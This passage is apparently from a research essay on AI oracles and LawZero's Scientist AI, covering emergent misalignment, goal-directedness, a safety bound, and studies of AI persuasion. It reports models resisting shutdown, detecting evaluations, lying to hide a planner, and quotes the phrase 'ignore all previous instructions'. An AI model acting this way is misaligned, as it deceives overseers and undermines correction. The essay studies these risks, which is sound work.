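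Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The functions that get those 992 sums right and nearly all the others wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they have never seen.

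Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks by rewarding mistakes on held-out examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on other data, and many of them lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training avoids the bad ones, so it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible schemers gives no evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

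They also doubt that a trained network has a separate component for its goal and a general engine that could pursue any goal placed there. Such an engine would have to store knowledge its present task doesn't need, and training the whole network for a particular task is usually more efficient. Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in the way people fear. In their example, a hospital program gets many operation plans from a language model, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it searched through vastly more plans, it would find some that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the management to prevent lawsuits.

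This refutes any counting argument that treats all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't refute other arguments for hidden aims. Networks may learn to add correctly because training favors simple functions, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives this bias toward simplicity as one of the reasons to expect inner search. *Scheming AIs* also gives arguments based on the course of training rather than on a count of its possible results. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early in training because the goal happens to correlate with good performance, then start protecting that goal once it understands that it is being trained.

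The addition example is also unusually favorable to the optimistic view, because it has only one obvious pattern. An oracle that learns from human ratings could find at least two, since saying what is true and saying what the raters believe would both fit most of the ratings. A tendency to learn natural patterns doesn't determine which of these the oracle will learn.

Belrose and Pope hold that if the training data show people pursuing goals, a model that imitates the data well can usefully be described as pursuing similar goals. They leave open which patterns the model will follow in unfamiliar situations. On their account, the goals to look for in a language model are recognisably human, which is less alarming than alien goals but does include the wish not to be switched off.

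### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this effect after fine-tuning, a short round of further training, on examples such as insecure computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data and scored its text answers. The model did not use tools in this test.

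They also tried to repair the damage by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it writes. They used a pattern associated with honesty that they had extracted from the original model.

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment score | Honesty score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| After fine-tuning on risky financial data | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
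| Fine-tuned, first steering method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned, second steering method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

Steering made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original on MASK, a separate benchmark for honesty, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty evidently doesn't guarantee good intentions, and a developer who monitored only honesty would have thought the model fully repaired.

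The fine-tuning rewarded only risky financial text. One explanation, which fits the idea of simulated characters, is that the easiest way to predict such text may be to predict a more reckless or malicious author, who would also give bad answers about other things. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that the tendency is partly there before the fine-tuning. The misalignment was broad but affected some questions much more than others. The network's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked with activity from both the pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions, so the later training can't be the whole explanation.

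Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a network that fitted the narrow data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong examples. This makes it less likely that emergent misalignment is an accident of one training run, though they used only one narrow fine-tuning task in their search.

These results matter for oracles mostly because they show how little control developers have over which character answers. They are weak evidence that a model has the kind of aim that a conflict requires. A model that gives a bad answer two times in five is unreliable, and its tone may be malicious, but the scores don't show that it chooses one answer to set up a later one.

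Most evidence of longer-lasting aims comes from models acting as agents. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies on deception and self-preservation, including one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished objectives. An oracle that has given its answer has no unfinished objective to protect, so these results don't directly apply to it. But they show that training can make a model capable of this behavior when it is given a longer task.

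### Whether anyone could certify an oracle as goal-free

A buyer might want a guarantee that an oracle has no goals of its own, but the meaning of that guarantee depends on what a goal is. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats being an optimiser as a fact about a system's internal workings, which its behaviour alone can't establish. Belrose and Pope take the opposite view, goal reductionism, in which a network has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a convenient label for a pattern in what it does. Belrose later explained that their case against counting arguments doesn't depend on goal reductionism, and that they included it to rule out one remaining defence of those arguments.

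*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses behaviour to measure how far a model applies its abilities to a goal it has been given. It tests the relevant abilities separately, works out the best the model could do with them, and compares this with what the model does. For example, a model that can estimate quantities accurately when it takes ten readings, but takes only two when it needs the estimate for a larger job, is capable but not very goal-directed. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of goal-directedness, but it doesn't test for goals that nobody assigned, which are what a buyer would worry about.

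Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if its behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. Reaching one particular square on a board counts as a goal in this sense, much more than collecting a small reward on every square does. They tested the definition in toy worlds but only explored how it might apply to language models. They also trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity.

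Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspecting a network's internals will reveal its goals, because different networks can pursue the same goal by very different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the networks were tiny, the "goals" were only two ways of separating points into groups, and the classifier was given the raw weights but not the networks' responses to any input. Zhang and colleagues got useful predictions about alignment from internal activity, which suggests that the choice of what to examine matters a great deal.

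Asking the oracle about its goals wouldn't help much either. Shkolnikov describes a game in which someone tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model runs without randomness up to that point, its internal state is identical in every game. Yet when it is later asked for the number with randomness switched on, it can give different answers in different games, so its earlier state did not determine a particular number. A model may likewise make up its earlier intentions when asked about them.

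Testing the oracle's behaviour also has limits. If every test question is about a settled fact that nobody will act on, an oracle that steers its readers and one that doesn't will give the same answers, as in the maze with no cheese. Bengio and colleagues note that models are getting better at detecting evaluations and adjusting to them. A clean record therefore shows only how the oracle behaves in situations its testers thought of and made convincing.

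A narrower guarantee is more realistic and doesn't require deciding what goals are. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false answers that would benefit the system with false answers that wouldn't. A model that prefers only the falsehoods that benefit it has some sensitivity to the effects of lying, while one that prefers both kinds is simply inaccurate. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour that arose without this sensitivity. In some cases, though, what the other party knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

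An oracle's testers could run a similar test using a finished medical trial. They would ask whether the treatment worked, sometimes telling the oracle that a ministry will act on its answer and sometimes that nobody will. The trial's result is the same in both cases, so the answer should be too. If the answer changes, how readers use it is influencing the oracle's output, and the buyer has good reason to return the oracle. If the answer doesn't change, the guarantee covers questions like that one. For its Scientist AI, LawZero would rather constrain the training process so that it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

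## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a system that would be very capable but have no aims. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Its intended uses are to help scientists with their research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people work out how to build smarter AI safely.

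In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the safety of the predictor, the central component of Scientist AI. Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to confine a superintelligence that already existed and might already have goals. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor in confinement, in a way that makes it unlikely to develop preferences about the world. If this works, the predictor won't meet the first or third condition for a conflict, because it won't choose answers for their effects or aim at anything beyond the answers themselves. It would still be very capable, and people would act on what it told them.

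### Recording who said what

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites all the training text as records of two kinds. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source wrote something at a particular time and place. If a company's press release claims that a drug works, the dataset contains only "The company stated on 3 May that the drug works", which is true even if the drug does not work.

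Recording text as something somebody said or wrote also works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an input such as "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, so it should have little effect on a predictor that never learned to follow instructions.

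Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on contextualised data would treat each copy only as further evidence about the people making the claim. Ordinary models may also pick up human aims by imitation. The predictor, by contrast, has to represent a company's wish to sell a drug in order to explain its press release, but it isn't trained to write as the company would.

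Nobody has published a complete method for contextualisation, which Bengio and colleagues specify only as a list of requirements. Factual records are also hard to separate from claims. Even a measured temperature usually reaches a dataset as somebody's report. Bengio and colleagues want to store scientific theories as claims, yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement.

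The distinction between claims and facts matters because the mathematics treats every record as true. If a laboratory invents a measurement, the predictor can learn that the laboratory is unreliable when the system stores the measurement as a claim, but must treat the measurement as true when the system stores it as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare and suggest checking the data and giving more cautious answers where the data might be wrong.

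### Training toward the Bayesian posterior

In the second stage, developers train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from adjusting initial probabilities, called the prior, according to how well each hypothesis explains the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability that the drug works is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The company would issue its press release with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The press release is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the drug works. Because the company would probably have issued it either way, it raises the odds only slightly, to 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 27 per cent. If a trial then produces measurements that are 16 times as likely if the drug works, the odds rise to 24 to 4, or a probability of 86 per cent.

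Bengio and colleagues' posterior does this for a vast collection of causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what in the world. The prior favours shorter programs. Nobody could calculate such a posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network receives a statement and returns a probability. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output might be 0.05. The training penalty is zero only if every answer equals the posterior probability.

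Most statements people care about, such as "The drug works", may never appear as factual records. A second network, the Explainer, therefore proposes unobserved statements that could explain a record. If the record contains a claim, one proposal must be that the claim is true. For the press release, another might be that the company needs to raise its share price. The predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so that together they explain the records better. When a user asks a question, the system can also sample several explanations, have the predictor evaluate them, and average the results. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes propose misleading explanations, provided the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

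Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can represent, not on what will happen after it answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong. More computing power should bring it closer to the posterior, but the posterior may be mistaken if the data are poor. The design starts from a randomly initialized network instead of an existing language model, so LawZero can't simply build on models that other developers have trained.

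### Releasing or withholding an answer

In the third stage, a scaffold releases or withholds the predictor's answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The scaffold then queries the predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the user sees the answer and if the user sees nothing. Releasing the answer has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

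Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Suppose the risk would be 1 per cent if the scaffold withheld the answer and 30 per cent if it released it. Releasing the answer would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. If the threshold is 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because doubling a small risk raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

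Answers that are each acceptable can together create a large risk. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.05, and the increases add up, a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the deployment as a whole, but somebody has to check or assume that even a perfect predictor's released answers would stay below it. The rule is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which is false when, for example, a doctor needs to know the antidote to a poison.

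When several forecasts are self-consistent, as 0.2 and 0.95 were for the bank, the scaffold must also choose among them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects that an oracle could pick the forecast that is better for humanity only if somebody had defined "better", a problem people hoped to avoid by using an oracle. The paper suggests using an oracle that ignores the effects of its own answer.

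Bengio and colleagues propose that the scaffold use a written rule, which people can inspect, to pick the safer forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could instead ignore consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 per cent, the rule picks 0.2 for this bank. But if a calm forecast would lower the risk to 0.02, the rule picks 0.95, which is closer to 50 per cent, and that forecast causes a bank run. A written safety rule seems better, even though somebody must decide which outcomes are bad.

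### What consequence invariance rules out

Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once deployed. This rules out rewarding the predictor for answers that users like, or choosing among saved versions by how well each performed after release. Developers can still train it to predict the consequences of its answers, because this rewards it for predicting a consequence correctly, not for causing it. They can also add the observed effects of its answers to the training data for a later version, treating them like any other records.

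The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A permitted relabelling swaps possible futures but leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart exactly alike. Suppose the prior makes events A and B equally likely, and two predictors are equally accurate, but one tends to bring about A and the other B. If training favours the first predictor because it tends to bring about A, then swapping A and B reverses which predictor training favours, so the training does not meet the definition.

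Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The published forecast sets the chance that it moves right, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent, so a forecast of 60 per cent makes the chance 60 per cent. Every forecast between the limits is therefore correct, and accuracy alone gives a predictor no basis for choosing among them.

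A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to +10. It would forecast a 75 per cent chance of moving right whenever the marker was below +10, and 25 per cent whenever it was above. The marker would drift to +10 and stay close to it, and every forecast would be correct.

Swapping the labels left and right shows that the steering predictor is not consequence-invariant. The swap would leave an invariant predictor unchanged, so that predictor would have to give the same chance of moving right from +5 as of moving left from −5. The steering predictor gives 75 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second. An invariant predictor could push the marker right from +5 only if it pushed equally hard to the left from −5, and a marker that started at 0 would then be as likely to end up near −10 as near +10.

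The same test does not detect a predictor that steers toward 0. That predictor gives a 75 per cent chance of moving left from +5 and a 75 per cent chance of moving right from −5, as the symmetry requires. Swapping left and right reveals any preference between +10 and −10 because it turns one into the other, but it cannot reveal a preference for 0, which stays where it is.

In a second example, the positions form a ring and a random draw after deployment decides where the marker starts. For any two positions, some permitted relabelling then turns one into the other, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them.

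The protection therefore depends on whether a relabelling can swap a harmful outcome with equally likely counterparts. Heads and tails on a fair coin can be swapped this way, but it is hard to think of a counterpart for an outcome like people losing the ability to switch the system off, because the relabelling would have to preserve everything known about the past and the laws that connect it to the future. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work. They also require only that the training be invariant, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly break some symmetries through ordinary errors.

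### The safety bound

Training that never rewards harm might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. To put a limit on this, the designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues then prove that:

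chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Predictors are sorted into bands by training penalty, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Some share of the randomly initialised networks in each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

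Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_shell is one in a billion. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common (C_bad = 1,000), the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the limit is one in ten. If C_bad is a billion or more, the limit is at least 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out.

The proof is short. Training ends in one of the bands. Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. This limit holds in every band, so it also holds for the average over all of them. Bengio and colleagues have not proved that C_bad and R_shell are small, which is the hard part.

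| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell is small | Assumed, with a geometric argument |
| C_bad is small | Assumed, because nothing in training rewards harm |
| The posterior's own released answers are safe enough | To be checked or assumed for each use |
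| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning for the predictor | Assumed, and open to testing |

The bound also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain nothing about some hazard, a predictor could be judged safe and still contribute to a disaster.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on it. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result assumes that the predictor converges on the questions users ask, and it doesn't cover what might happen before then.

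### Whether dangerous predictors are rare, and stay rare

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to show why R_shell should be small. Suppose a severe harm requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, and one in 100 comparable predictors would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the predictors would make all 10,000. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

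The assumption that these errors are independent is doubtful. A predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with an unhappy user is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one in 100,000 comparable predictors had learned this, R_shell would be at least one in 100,000, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Their geometric argument has a similar weakness. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, and the harm depends on errors in 100 of those dimensions. On average, a random direction has only one ten-thousandth of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. If the harm requires half of the squared length to be there, the chance is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹⁰⁰⁰ by Bengio and colleagues' formula. But that assumes all directions are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues warn that the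 advantage could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that hardly change the training penalty, since many more predictors would then have them.

R_shell would be hard to measure directly. Nearly all random networks predict very badly, so sampling them would almost never produce one from the band that matters, the band of excellent predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics to search narrow bands for dangerous predictors. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

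C_bad is the more worrying factor. Dangerous predictors are vanishingly rare among random networks, but so are networks that can translate French, and training finds those reliably because it rewards translation. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in their training rewards harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does respond to. They propose comparing networks with the same penalty to see whether features such as gradient size predict which networks are dangerous.

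One such feature might be an inner optimiser, since searching for good answers could help a network predict well. Suppose one in a million random networks in some band contains a general planner, and one in 1,000 of those is dangerous, so the dangerous share is one in a billion. If training nearly always produces a planner, that share rises to about one in 1,000. C_bad is then about a million, even though training never rewarded harm.

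Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce a coordinated series of wrong answers, which training penalises. But the penalty may be slight. Suppose questions about safety make up 1 per cent of training, and the predictor lies on one in a million of those, giving a probability of 0.01 per cent when the posterior probability is 30 per cent. This raises its average logarithmic penalty by about 0.00000002. A difference that small would be difficult to detect and even harder to remove.

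The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to carry out a plan over many answers. The same network handles every query, so it could coordinate its answers by following the same policy each time.

None of this shows that C_bad is large. A predictor trained this way gets no reward for pleasing raters or influencing events, which removes two of the best-understood ways a network can acquire an unwanted aim. That is a good reason to prefer it to a chatbot trained on human approval, even if nobody can yet quantify the remaining risk.

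### Beliefs the predictor does not report

A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Getting a capable AI to report what it believes is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

Suppose a new heart implant causes damage that standard scans miss. Cardiologists examine the patients and write "no damage". A network that is good at predicting which patients will die may in effect represent the damage. Asked whether the implant is safe, it could answer from that representation or say what a cardiologist would say. In the cases people can check, the cardiologists are usually right, so both methods give the same answer and it is hard to train the network to use one rather than the other. The answers differ only when the experts are wrong, which is when people would most want the system's help.

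Ordinary language models are especially prone to this problem because they learn what people would write. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the plan, describes Scientist AI as a way to query what the model believes directly, in plain language. "The implant is safe" and "A cardiologist wrote that the implant is safe" are separate queries, and the Explainer must include the first among the possible explanations of the second.

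Bengio and colleagues expect the first query to acquire its ordinary meaning because a single fact about the implant can explain many records, including scans, deaths and patients' complaints, while cardiologists' beliefs mainly explain what cardiologists write. This argument is convincing once patients have started to die, but less so for damage that has not yet left a trace in any record, because the data then fit both meanings equally well. Bengio and colleagues propose tests for this problem, such as comparing the answers to the two queries and checking whether the answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase.

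Some of what a network represents may also be impossible to put into words. When the system explains an answer, the predictor assigns a probability to each statement in the explanation, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. This discourages explanations that reach a false conclusion through steps that all look plausible. It doesn't address information that is never expressed as a statement, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem.

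They argue that the safety bound doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden belief is dangerous in their sense only if it leads to coordinated wrong answers, which the bound already covers. That is correct, but the argument then rests entirely on C_bad and R_shell again. Even without a hidden aim, the guardrail could also miss the implant's damage because what the network represents never reached the answer.

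### Whether a system can learn causes without acting

A guardrail must predict what would happen if somebody did something, and records of what usually happens may not be enough for that. Suppose half of a population takes a vitamin, and 80 per cent of them are healthy, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. The vitamin may improve people's health, or healthy people may be more inclined to buy vitamins. Both theories fit the records. But if everybody took the vitamin, 80 per cent would be healthy under the first theory and 70 per cent, the same as now, under the second.

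A researcher can settle the question by giving the vitamin to people chosen at random. The objection to Scientist AI is that it never acts, so it can't run such an experiment and will never learn what causes what.

The predictor can learn about causes from other people's experiments, which weakens this objection. Its data would include medical trials and laboratory measurements, and anyone who reads a report of a randomised trial can learn about causes without treating any patients. If nobody has run a trial of the vitamin, the predictor would keep both theories. With equal weight on each, it would predict that 75 per cent of people would be healthy if everybody took the vitamin. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that it would have no drive to resolve the uncertainty by intervening in the world.

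In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed using the predictor's probabilities to design experiments. The predictor could calculate that a trial of the vitamin would distinguish between the two theories, and people would then decide whether to run it. The system can therefore learn about causes without becoming an agent, but it depends on agents having acted. Its knowledge will be weakest for actions that nobody has tried, such as the first release of a new organism. A guardrail should be very uncertain about such actions and withhold approval, which may be wise but will frustrate people who want to go ahead.

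A competitor that runs its own experiments might learn faster than Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold search databases and run code, as long as the predictor receives the results only as further information. If developers trained the predictor on feedback from its own interactions with the world, the safety argument would no longer apply.

The predictor's answers can change the events it predicts, but its training data contain no record of what happens when people read those answers. During training, developers ask how likely an event would be if the system output a particular number. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. One suggestion from the 2026 paper is to set up small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and add the results to the training data.

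### Honest answers that do harm

A perfectly honest predictor would give a high probability to the statement "This plan will eliminate the disease" even if the plan worked by killing every carrier. LawZero says its training avoids producing a sycophant or a schemer, but concedes that it doesn't make the predictor morally good. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no preference about whether anyone takes that action.

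The guardrail should stop this plan if its designers listed mass death among the harmful events. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They can manage with an imperfect definition because only the guardrail uses it, so a mistake in the definition doesn't give the predictor a goal.

An imperfect guardrail is less reassuring if somebody uses the predictor to search for plans, for instance as `predict` in Karnofsky's program. As with a human reviewer, the more harmful plans the search finds, the more likely one will get past the guardrail.

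The safety bound doesn't cover a search of this kind. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents and other systems built on the predictor, deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deployments in which several predictors interact, and questions written to fool the system. Misuse and honest mistakes are not conflicts with the AI, but an agent built on the predictor could meet all five conditions for conflict. People could at least read the agent's aim in its code, unless the developers had used another trained network to set that aim.

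### What LawZero still has to test

Bengio and colleagues present a theoretical case and report no experiments with a trained predictor. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanies the paper, nevertheless states that under clearly stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. Those conditions include both factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a guardrail that withholds more answers is safer and less useful.

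Some parts of the design would be fairly easy to test. If a system gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 50 per cent chance of no rain, somebody could sell it a bet on each for a total of £1.10 and never pay out more than £1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses bets like these to test ordinary language models for coherence. It also measures how far their probabilities are from the correct Bayesian ones, and whether the errors lead them to choose worse experiments. A trained Scientist AI could take the same tests, and should do better than an ordinary model if its training works as intended. Good results would support the case for its accuracy but provide little evidence about C_bad.

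LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI will initially monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions whose estimated risk is too high.

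## What answers do through the people who read them

An oracle's answers affect the world only once somebody reads them. How much it could achieve through them depends on whether readers believe the answers and act on them, and researchers have measured both with language models. They instructed the models to persuade in some experiments but not in others, and the experiments without that instruction are closer to an oracle's situation.

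### Models with instructions to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders who could win up to £1,000. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

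| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
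| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They still lost after coaching that let them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. This gives some support to the low-bandwidth oracle, which is allowed to give only very short answers. But 50 words is evidently too long, since the models were still as persuasive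 as some of the best debaters in the world.

The claims could persuade people without being true. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is discouraging even for questions much simpler than a superhuman plan that nobody can check, because an oracle's reader is supposed to reject bad answers.

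In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the model by 21.3p.

Most of the models' effect on opinions wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. A health minister deciding whether to adopt an oracle's plan would have more to lose and would have advisers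 to consult.

In all four experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. They also told the models to supply plenty of information on the policy questions and, for the donations, to explain what a gift would achieve. The results therefore show how much a system can influence people through text when it, or a person directing it, aims to do so, but not that an oracle would try to influence people unasked.

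### Influence that nobody asked for

People often act on a model's advice even when it has no instructions to persuade them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed the model's advice. But 59.5 per cent of the control group said the same, which suggests that some people say yes regardless of what they did, so the 16-point gap between the groups is a better guide to the advice's influence than the 75.6 per cent figure.

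Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62 per cent reported following the model's advice. The advice was mostly sensible, though. The researchers found possible harm in only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages, and a filter blocked those before anyone read them, so the trial can't show how many people would have followed bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. That offers some protection against a clumsy adviser, but a capable system could supply a justification that looks good.

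Factual answers can shift opinions too. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and a 1968 student protest movement. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the corresponding Wikipedia entries. Those who read GPT-4o's version expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events, although the information was accurate and nobody had asked the model for a slant. The researchers attribute the effect to biases acquired in training that affect how the model frames a story.

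Other experiments found similar effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position the model had expressed in separate tests. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports directional shifts in spoken conversations even when the model had no side to argue for.

A model can influence its readers without having a goal, much as an old encyclopedia does. Any summary of a strike leaves out most of what happened, and a model trained on slanted accounts will tend to leave out the same things those accounts did. GPT-4o's summaries would presumably have the same slant if nobody read them, so the model is not choosing its words for their effect on readers.

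It is harder to tell whether models sometimes try to persuade people without being asked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of their simulated everyday conversations. But the most common techniques were appeals to logic and to numbers, which any good answer to a medical question would also contain. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) used a narrower test, checking whether a model tried to talk a simulated user into a claim the user had expressed little belief in. On plainly harmful topics, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B never tried in its first reply, even after researchers had steered its internal activity towards an "evil" persona. That is mildly reassuring, but larger models may behave differently.

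### Telling people they are right

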